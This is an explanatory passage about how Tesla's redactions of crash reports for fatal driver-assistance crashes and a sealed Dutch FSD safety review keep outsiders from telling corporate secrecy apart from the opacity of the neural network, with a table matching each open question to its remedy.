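Withheld crash data is easy to confuse with opacity of the network, because both leave outsiders without an explanation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 that the news site Electrek had matched to Tesla's reports. One Tesla was stopped in a freeway lane in Florida and the other in a freeway lane in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both from behind, and both drivers died. The reports confirm that each car was stationary with a driver-assistance system engaged, but Tesla had redacted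 the crash description, the software version and the field for the system's operating area as confidential business information.

The public therefore cannot tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars, or whether something else happened. Without the software version, outside researchers also can't count crashes by version. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports similar redactions after a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it, so the missing details could count for or against Tesla.

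The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 under an existing UN regulation and, at Tesla's request, sealed its own safety review, so outsiders can't check the review for errors like those visible in SMIRK's documents.

A regulator can see more than the public. In the EA26002 inquiry, Tesla can request confidential treatment for parts of its reply, but it has to justify the request and supply both a full version and a redacted one. Even the full version may leave questions open, and they need different remedies:

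| Question | Main obstacle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which software version was running? | secrecy | publishing the entry |
| Did the network report the vehicle ahead? | secrecy, if the car saved its outputs | access to the logs |
| How many similar crashes were there? | incomplete or inconsistent records | better labelling of incidents |
| Why did the network lose the vehicle in the glare? | opacity of the network | tests with altered images, retraining |

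Companies have legitimate reasons to keep a large labelled dataset secret, because it is expensive and a competitor could learn from it. Those reasons are much weaker for a software version or a short account of how a crash happened. Fear of liability also makes companies secretive, even where no real car exists. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what to SMIRK.
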